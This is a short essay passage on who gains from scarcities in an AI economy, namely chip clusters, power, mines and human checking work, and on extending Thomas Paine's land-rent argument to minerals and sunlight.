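Chips mostly belong to cloud companies and their shareholders, and AI companies reserve many of the largest clusters for four or five years at a time. The income from power stations and mines also goes mostly to their owners, whose share grows if robots do the work.

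Checking is the exception, since it pays wages as long as people do it. But most of those wages would go to experienced specialists, at least until AI could replace them too. A 22-year-old who rents a flat, owns no shares and can't get a first job would pay more because of several of these scarcities and earn nothing from any of them. Thomas Paine proposed making landowners pay rent to everyone else. His argument extends easily to minerals and sunlight, because nobody made them, but less easily to a chip that somebody paid to build.
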